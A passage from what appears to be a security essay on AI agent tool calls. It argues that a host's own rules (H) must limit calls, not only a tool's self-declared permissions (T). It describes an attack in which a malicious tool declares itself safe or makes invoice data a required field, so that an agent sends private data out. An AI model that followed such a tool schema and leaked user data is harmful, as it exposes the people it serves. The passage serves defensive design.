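A false declaration can then block useful work, but it can't get a forbidden call through. If the host skips its own check whenever the tool is declared safe, the agent can make any call in H ∪ T, and a malicious tool author can make T as large as they like. A host makes this mistake when it drops its confirmation dialog because of an unknown server's read-only declaration.

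Even if a call must satisfy both T and H, much still depends on H, the host's own rules. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the attacker could have made the thirty unpaid invoices a required field, and a call that included them would satisfy T. Only a rule in H limiting what that server may receive would block the call.

Writing H takes the most work, and the framework audit found that popular libraries leave it to developers. A company with hundreds of tools probably can't write detailed rules for all of them, so it could start with the few that can do the most harm. For a weather tool that runs in a sandbox and receives no private data, the published schema and a clear description may be enough.
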